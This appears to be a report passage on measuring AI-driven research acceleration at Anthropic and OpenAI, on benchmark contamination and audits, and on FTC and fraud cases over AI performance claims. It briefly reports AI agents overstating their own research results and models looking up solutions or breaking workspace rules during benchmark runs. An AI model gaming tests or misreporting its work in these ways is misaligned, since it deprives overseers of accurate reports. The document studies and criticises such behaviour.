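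Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

A low starting rate would inflate the ratio even if the recent scores are right. If the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and now rises by 19, the ratio is 1.9. If the earlier rate should have been 13 points, because the old tests missed some of the improvement or because Anthropic had an unusually slow period, the ratio falls to about 1.5.

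Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise steady progress. Including the later internal models makes that explanation harder to maintain and a lasting change more plausible. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of these internal models between July and October.

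Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the real figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or a model can grade. Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned that messier work might not have sped up as much.

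### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. The remaining possible causes include AI assistance, hiring, and ideas that researchers would have had anyway. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas.

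METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%, and that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. The 80% is a share of the acceleration, not of Anthropic's total progress. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and progress without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times the old pace. This division is rough because the causes may reinforce one another, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on AI's share.

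AI contributed mostly by helping people do research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although staff saw early signs that this might change.

These findings contradict some low forecasts. Greenblatt's guess of 1.55x, put into his own formula, implies that AI progress was only about 18% faster in April. Mowshowitz writes that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. Greenblatt had good reasons to doubt the 4x poll, but he still underestimated the trend. The METR team's change of mind is some evidence that its expectations did not determine its findings.

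### Why 12x and 1.9x can both appear

During METR's visit, Anthropic's staff also estimated their own productivity in informal Slack polls by adding emoji reactions to a message. In October, users of the most capable internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that gain. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

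| Figure for Anthropic in 2026 | What it measures | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 4x (April) | Staff's estimate of their own productivity | Working without AI |
| 8x (second quarter) | Merged code per contributor | 2021–2024 |
| 12x (October) | Staff's estimate of their own productivity | Working without AI |
| 1.9x (October) | Yearly rise in AECI | The rate before October 2025 |

The comparisons in the last two rows have different starting points. Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI before October 2025. If AI made research 1.2 times as fast then and 2.3 times as fast now, compared with working without AI, research would be about 1.9 times as fast now as it was then.

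The larger difference is between a person's work and a company's progress. A researcher may set up an experiment 12 times as fast but still wait for the computing to run it, and the idea may not work. In the bottleneck formula, doing half of the work 12 times as fast speeds up the whole by a factor of 1.85. This is close to METR's 1.9 only by coincidence, since nobody has measured what share of the work is sped up and the starting points differ. But the calculation shows that a researcher's own work can speed up greatly while the company's progress speeds up much less.

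The poll's 12x figure could also be wrong about how much AI speeds up the staff's own work. If it were serial labour acceleration in Greenblatt's sense, his formula would predict AI progress nearly three times as fast, at the top of the range METR considered plausible. The staff were more likely estimating how long their current tasks would take without AI, which is the kind of speedup measured by the 10x figure in the dashboard example.

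### The redacted evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR kept the right to say where a redaction mattered to its conclusions.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he justified them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, and someone worried about the speed of AI progress might agree with the second. But readers still have an AECI estimate that ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and they have to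 trust that the evidence they can't see justified METR in settling near 2. METR itself thinks the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

The redactions matter particularly for forecasts because outsiders cannot check METR's analysis of bottlenecks at all. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it was not confident in its current view.

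### The August risk report

Three months earlier, Anthropic had publicly estimated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. The estimate appeared in its August risk report, as described in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

METR could read the private version, which was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

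This was underclaiming by a developer. The central estimate was below 2, so the public sentence was literally defensible, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5. It also left out the company's doubt about whether the true figure was above or below 2.

The number 2 mattered because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when the company observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research, and the change is plausibly due to AI. This policy gave Anthropic a reason to prefer an estimate just under 2, but the company was also preparing to sell shares, which gave it a reason to prefer a high estimate. Its motives therefore do not show which way it erred.

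METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thought the public evidence showed that Anthropic had crossed it.

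That reading is reasonable but not certain, because METR and the policy use different baselines. METR compared the recent rate with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. If the period METR used was unusually slow, 1.9 times its rate could be well under twice the policy's baseline. However, the word "expects" makes the threshold easier to meet. Anthropic's share filing first said that the company might imminently meet the threshold. On November 10 the company amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

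### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed real research tasks without human help, and breaks down the success rates by how long the tasks would take a person.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 (%) | October 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23 | 46 |
| 4–8 hours | 13 | 35 |

Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing software that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

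A success rate is easier to interpret than a poll answer, but it does not directly measure speed-up. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and briefing an agent and checking its work takes 15 minutes. If the agent fails, the person does the task by hand. At a success rate of 23%, the average time is 0.25 + 0.77 × 3 = 2.56 hours, a gain of about 1.2x. At 46%, it is 1.87 hours, a gain of 1.6x. The gain would be larger if failed attempts contained useful work, and smaller if people missed errors in the agent's work. TechRadar reports that seemingly complete tasks can contain mistakes that take a lot of work to correct, and in earlier experiments Epoch AI found agents overstating their own research results.

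OpenAI's staff also chose which tasks to give to agents. The success rate can rise without any improvement in the models if staff learn which tasks suit agents, and it can stay flat while the models improve if staff start giving them harder tasks. Sorting tasks by length removes part of this problem, but two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

OpenAI also reported that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, up from $1,500 in September. Spending is an input to research and a poor measure of its output. In an earlier instalment, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the company wrote that researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, but that overall progress probably would not keep up with those measures.

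The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's models improved much faster at predicting text in 2026, and that the company attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing and only partly to automation. OpenAI therefore gives AI less credit than METR did in its 80% estimate for Anthropic. The two accounts do not contradict each other, because they concern different companies and measures, but they are a reason not to apply the Anthropic figure to the whole industry.

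In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that agents in real laboratories handle much shorter tasks than METR's time horizons suggest, and that the gap is growing. The October success rates imply a 50% time horizon of only two or three hours on OpenAI's research, compared with at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. But METR's tasks are cleaner than real research, so both figures can be right.

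Whether the gap is growing depends on the success rate. Fitting METR's curve to the two rows of OpenAI's table, assuming typical task lengths of three and six hours, gives a 50% horizon of about 54 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October. At that rate the horizon doubles roughly every five months, close to the rates METR has found on its own tasks. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 17. Both 80% figures are extrapolations from longer tasks and could be far off, but they are consistent with Naam's observation that the horizon at 80% success has grown slowly. An agent that completes half of its three-hour tasks can save a researcher a lot of time, but the researcher still has to check the result of every task.

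## Independent checks and legal penalties

OpenAI's task success rates and Anthropic's productivity polls come from internal records, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurements. Public benchmark scores are easier to check because anyone with an account can ask the same model the same questions. How much a checker can catch depends mainly on what the company lets them see. Regulators and prosecutors can demand documents that companies want to keep private, but they act slowly and mostly against specific false statements.

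### Rerunning public models

Outsiders can check a public model's published score by running the benchmark again, as Epoch AI did with GPQA Diamond. They need little more than a customer account and money. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run by researchers at Princeton University, lists the cost of each run. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, one run cost $4.16 with DeepSeek R1 and $585.71 with o3, both 2025 models. Neither model solved any of the tasks. At o3's cost per task, running all 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified eight times would cost about $47,000.

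A rerun repeats any fault in the questions or the answer key. It also cannot show how many variants a developer tested before release.

Outside evaluators' own tools can also be faulty. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes an audit of agent leaderboards, including HAL. Some listed costs were off by a factor of two, while others on the same chart were not. A 13-point gap between two scaffolds closed once the auditors graded every run. In another case, regrading lowered a score from 0.99 to 0.17. Each error came from components that worked reasonably on their own but interacted badly, so a new scaffold can introduce the same kind of error.

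HAL's maintainers responded quickly, but fixing the code did not change the numbers already on the leaderboard, because HAL had computed them once and archived them. The auditors could find the errors only because HAL publishes its code and the full records of its runs, but publishing records doesn't mean that anyone will read them.

*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) includes a quick check for leaks that outsiders can run. For each of 20 tasks, the auditors fixed two web searches in advance, one for the task's identifier and one for a distinctive ten-token passage from its description. They then looked for the task or its solution in the top ten results. They sensibly treated a hit only as a lead, since a model may not have found a solution that a search engine can find.

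### Private tests

An evaluator who keeps the questions secret can test a model on problems it has probably never seen. This works only while the questions stay secret, but testing a commercial model usually means sending them to its developer's servers. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) objects that private and paid evaluations limit access and rely on their owners' goodwill to stay relevant. An owner can also take money from a company it tests, as Epoch AI did from OpenAI for FrontierMath.

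Keeping test questions secret also makes errors in them harder to find. Any programmer could compare SWE-bench Verified's tests with the bug reports. Few mathematicians could check FrontierMath's secret problems, and Epoch's estimate of the share that were flawed rose from 7% to 42%. Test owners can make errors easier to find by publishing old questions once they have replaced them.

Companies also have their own private tests, which are secret but not independent. Jatin Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, gives several examples. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on a benchmark called Expert-SWE (Internal), up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It gave no results for other companies' models and did not describe the tasks or how it had vetted them. Cursor's announcement of Composer 2.5 led with Cursor's own benchmark. These gains may be real, and an unpublished test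 may well be less contaminated than a public one, but readers have to rely on the company's own account.

### Access to internal data

Outsiders cannot test some claims on their own, such as how fast a company's unreleased models are improving. METR could examine that question at Anthropic only because the company gave it access, and Anthropic controlled what METR could see and publish.

A less cooperative company could use the same powers to hide a bad result, or invite no evaluators at all. Companies that expect an unflattering report are probably the least likely to ask for one, so a favourable report on one company is weak evidence about the others. Evaluators who hope to be invited back also have a reason to be gentle, even if they take no fee. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's August risk report, which is some evidence that it resisted this pressure.

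### Ganhotra's audit trail

Ganhotra wants people to stop trusting leaderboards without an audit trail. His main example is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI introduced and abandoned after 18 months. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation five months later. In *Separating signal from noise* (July 2026), it estimated that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks were broken.

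By then the best score on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of those tasks were broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. It may have memorized or looked up the fixes, or some of the tests may have been too lenient.

Ganhotra would have publishers attach the following to every score:

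- the results of the manual review, including what the reviewers removed
- any requirements that the tests assume but the task does not mention, such as the name of a function
- the steps taken to limit leaks
- the uncertainty that remains
- a second score on any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest

He would hold companies' internal benchmarks to the same standard.

The manual review is the expensive part. For SWE-bench Verified, three engineers checked each of 1,699 problems, for a total of about 5,100 checks. At half an hour each, these would take about 2,550 hours, well over a year of full-time work for one engineer. A university group may not be able to afford this, so requiring it could leave more of the testing to companies.

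AI can now do some of the checking. In its audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI used automatic screening to flag suspicious tasks, then had agents examine them more closely. According to Ganhotra, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. In *UserSWE* (2026), a test of coding agents in conversation with users, a person spends about a day after each batch of runs reading the records and adding rules for any new kinds of failure. An agent then applies the resulting 13-item checklist. A flagged score counts as untrustworthy only if the flagged behaviour changed the verdict.

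Listing the hidden requirements takes little effort once reviewers have found them, but future models could memorise a public list. Adding the missing requirement to the task description would usually be better, because it fixes the task.

The second score can mislead. Suppose a model solves 400 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, including 20 of the 82 that OpenAI found to be flawed. It scores 80% overall and 380 out of 418, or 91%, on the rest. But OpenAI looked for flaws only among problems that o3 often failed, so leaving out the 82 probably also makes the test easier. Outsiders cannot calculate this score for real models because OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, as Ganhotra points out.

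An audit trail would not have prevented the problems with SWE-bench Verified, because in 2024 it would have described a careful human review and reassured most readers. Publishers would have to keep updating the trail as stronger models expose new flaws.

Checking whether a record exists is much easier than checking whether it is right. *Benchmark Contamination* includes a manual for scoring this kind of disclosure and applies it to 41 documents, including 12 system cards. The reader takes the first capability score in each document and marks each item as reported, partly reported, absent or not applicable. A publisher could still get full marks for disclosing a leak check that missed most of the leaks.

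### Hardt on rankings

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt has written a book about benchmarks, which he calls "the mistake that made machine learning". According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they drove progress anyway. One reason he found is that a benchmark can rank models well even when it is a poor measure of how good each one is.

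In terms of true capability C and bias b, and ignoring chance, a benchmark puts model A above model B whenever

C_A − C_B > b_B − b_A

A bias that both models share cancels out when their scores are compared, as it does in measurements of progress. The better model still ranks higher, even though the scores may be nearly useless as estimates of ability.

The best evidence comes from image recognition. For years, researchers compared models on the same test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and many worried that the models had gradually been fitted to those images. In 2019 Ben Recht (the critic of METR's first trial) and three colleagues built a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as possible. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set. But they ranked in nearly the same order, and gains on the old images came with larger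 gains on the new ones.

In 2024, Olawale Salaudeen and Hardt ran a harsher test. They built ImageNot, a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately very different, and retrained important model designs from different years on it. The designs ranked exactly as they had on ImageNet.

The image models in these experiments had learned from the same training set, which helped keep their biases similar. Developers of language models choose their own training data, and some include far more material that resembles the benchmarks. Hardt, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and Florian Dorner showed in 2024 that this practice, which they call training on the test task, can make one family of models look better than another. It is legitimate, unlike training on leaked answers, but it breaks the assumption that biases are similar. Their remedy is to give every model the same practice material before the test,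 which is hard for outsiders to do with a closed model.

Rankings of close competitors are also less reliable, because a small difference in bias can reverse their order. In the audit of agent leaderboards, none of the errors changed which generation of models was stronger, but one created the 13-point gap between two scaffolds. Llama 4 Maverick is a worse case, since switching variants moved it 30 places.

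Even a perfect ranking of AI agents doesn't show how often each one makes mistakes. A company choosing between two coding agents may only need to know which is better, but a hospital deciding whether to let any agent update patient records needs to know the error rate, because the best agent available might still make too many mistakes. METR made a similar distinction when it published its maintainers' verdicts on AI-written code. It did not object to comparing models by their benchmark scores, but warned that it is difficult to infer real-world ability from those scores.

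### Workado's 98.3%

A misleading score can become a legal problem when a company uses it to sell something. Section 5(a) of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, can act against a performance claim that is false or misleading. It can also act if the company lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim, even if nobody has proved the claim wrong.

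Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, sold a tool that was supposed to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. It advertised an accuracy of 98.3% and charged $49 a month for unlimited use. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and Workado took the 98.3% from their results on academic text.

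Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy and other plain language. On non-academic text, the best overall accuracy the students reported was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Workado had not run its own tests for these uses. It also advertised the tool for text from Claude and Bard, although the only AI text in the training data came from ChatGPT. The students had published all their results, so anyone could have caught the error by comparing the advertisement with them, without running new tests.

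The FTC also made a measurement error when it announced the case, understating the accuracy of a tool that was still far worse than advertised. Its press release gave 53% as the tool's "accuracy rate", and an official said the product did no better than a coin toss. But 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that the model caught, which leaves out how it did on human writing. If the students' two figures, 53.2% and 74.5%, come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model correctly recognised about 96% of the human ones, because 74.5 is the average of 53.2 and 95.8. A coin toss would wrongly flag half of the human texts.

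The FTC proposed a settlement with Workado in April 2025, and the commissioners gave it final approval 3–0. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* dates the approval to August 28. Workado may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence, and it must keep that evidence and notify customers of the settlement. Within a day of making a claim about a detector, it must also post a description of its evidence on the product's web page, a requirement that resembles Ganhotra's audit trail. The terms set out in the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) contain no fine, but breaking a final order can cost up to $53,088 per violation. Most of the order lasts 20 years.

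The amount of evidence required remains unsettled. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) says companies will probably need information about how a model was trained and tested. The case was also slow. Workado's advertisements ran from at least November 2022 until about June 2024, and the final order came 14 months later, by which time a frontier model might have had several successors.

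### Nate's automation rate

Nate was a shopping app that offered to complete a purchase on any retail website with one tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that its AI did this without human intervention, apart from certain "edge cases". In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud. Their announcement, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, alleges that the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent", and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. Prosecutors allege that he raised more than $40 million, while the Securities and Exchange Commission, which filed a parallel civil case, alleges over $42 million.

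Test purchases, even private ones, would not have revealed whether software or a person was filling in the form, because an outsider who ordered sneakers through the app would have received them either way. The decisive evidence was an internal dashboard that showed the automation rate. Prosecutors say that Saniger restricted access to it and told employees to keep the rate secret. According to Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), he also allegedly prioritized investors' orders so that their purchases would go smoothly, and claimed a "success" rate of 93% to 97%. A purchase success rate can be high even if no purchases are automated.

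These are allegations. Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025, and the court released him on a $250,000 bond that allows him to live in Spain, MLex reported. In June 2026 Quinn Emanuel described both cases as in their early stages, with pretrial motions due in September and a conference in the criminal case set for November 5.

The law firm calls it the first such case to head towards trial rather than settlement. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid penalties of $225,000 and $175,000 over AI claims that the Securities and Exchange Commission found false. They did not admit or deny the findings. Such settlements leave open how far the law extends. The former head of Kubient, an advertising company accused of inventing results for its fraud-detection AI, pleaded guilty and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

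### Why selective scores escape

In each of these cases, the authorities could compare a specific claim with a fact that contradicted it. Workado advertised 98.3% accuracy, but the published tests on ordinary text gave 74.5%. Nate allegedly promised automation but used people. If an AI company loses to its rival on 14 of 20 benchmarks and publishes only the other six, there is no such contradiction, because every number in its table is correct and the company can produce the evidence for it.

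True statements can still be illegal if omissions make them misleading. But to penalize a company for a benchmark table, the authorities would have to show what readers took the table to mean and why the missing results mattered to them. That is difficult when the table names every benchmark and explains the settings in a footnote. Meta, for example, wrote that Llama 4's score of 1417 belonged to an "experimental chat version", so a prosecutor would have to argue that readers missed or misunderstood those words. Boasts such as "best in its class" are even harder to prosecute because they are too vague to prove false.

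Baack and colleagues argue that the benchmarks companies highlight serve market positioning more than scientific comparison. If they are right, the most common kind of overclaim in AI releases is one of the hardest to punish. Legal pressure could make the problem worse. Quinn Emanuel, which advises companies facing such cases, tells them to take particular care with concrete, verifiable figures. A company could follow that advice by keeping better evidence for its figures, but it could also replace them with adjectives, leaving outsiders less to check.

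### Reading a new claim

Readers cannot demand a company's records, but they can work through a few questions in order:

1. What did the testers test? Look for the exact model, the tasks and how many there were.
2. Who ran the test, and did they gain from a high or a low score?
3. How many attempts did the system get, and did the score count the average, the best or only a perfect record?
4. What tools, computing budget, internet access and human help did it have?
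5. Who or what graded the answers, and did anyone check the grader?
6. What is the comparison, and did the other system face the same conditions?

A missing answer does not make a claim false, but it limits what the claim can support.

*OWE-Bench* (2026), released in November, ranks 14 models on long engineering tasks. If the developer of the top model announced that it had built the world's best AI engineer, the claim would rest on 26 tasks, which are a small sample of engineering. The scores come from the benchmark's publishers, so the developer did not grade its own model unless it helped make the benchmark. Each model's score is an average of 208 attempts, eight per task, so one lucky run could not have put the top model first.

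The conditions and grading are unusually well documented. Agents could search only a snapshot of the web from before the tasks became public. A separate offline program held the hidden inputs and correct answers and graded the attempts. The publishers reviewed all 2,912 attempts and set eight scores to zero, six because a model had looked up a design and two because a model had broken workspace rules. These changes lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points and changed no ranks. The publishers acknowledge that finding no cheating in the other attempts does not prove there was none.

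The comparison is the weak point because 26 tasks leave a lot of room for chance, even though all 14 models faced the same ones. If a model's scores vary from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points, the 95% interval for its average is about 11.5 points either way. A reader would want to see the top two models compared task by task before accepting even a 5-point lead. The developer could fairly say that its model had the highest average of the 14 on these tasks, but calling it "the world's best AI engineer" would be an overclaim.
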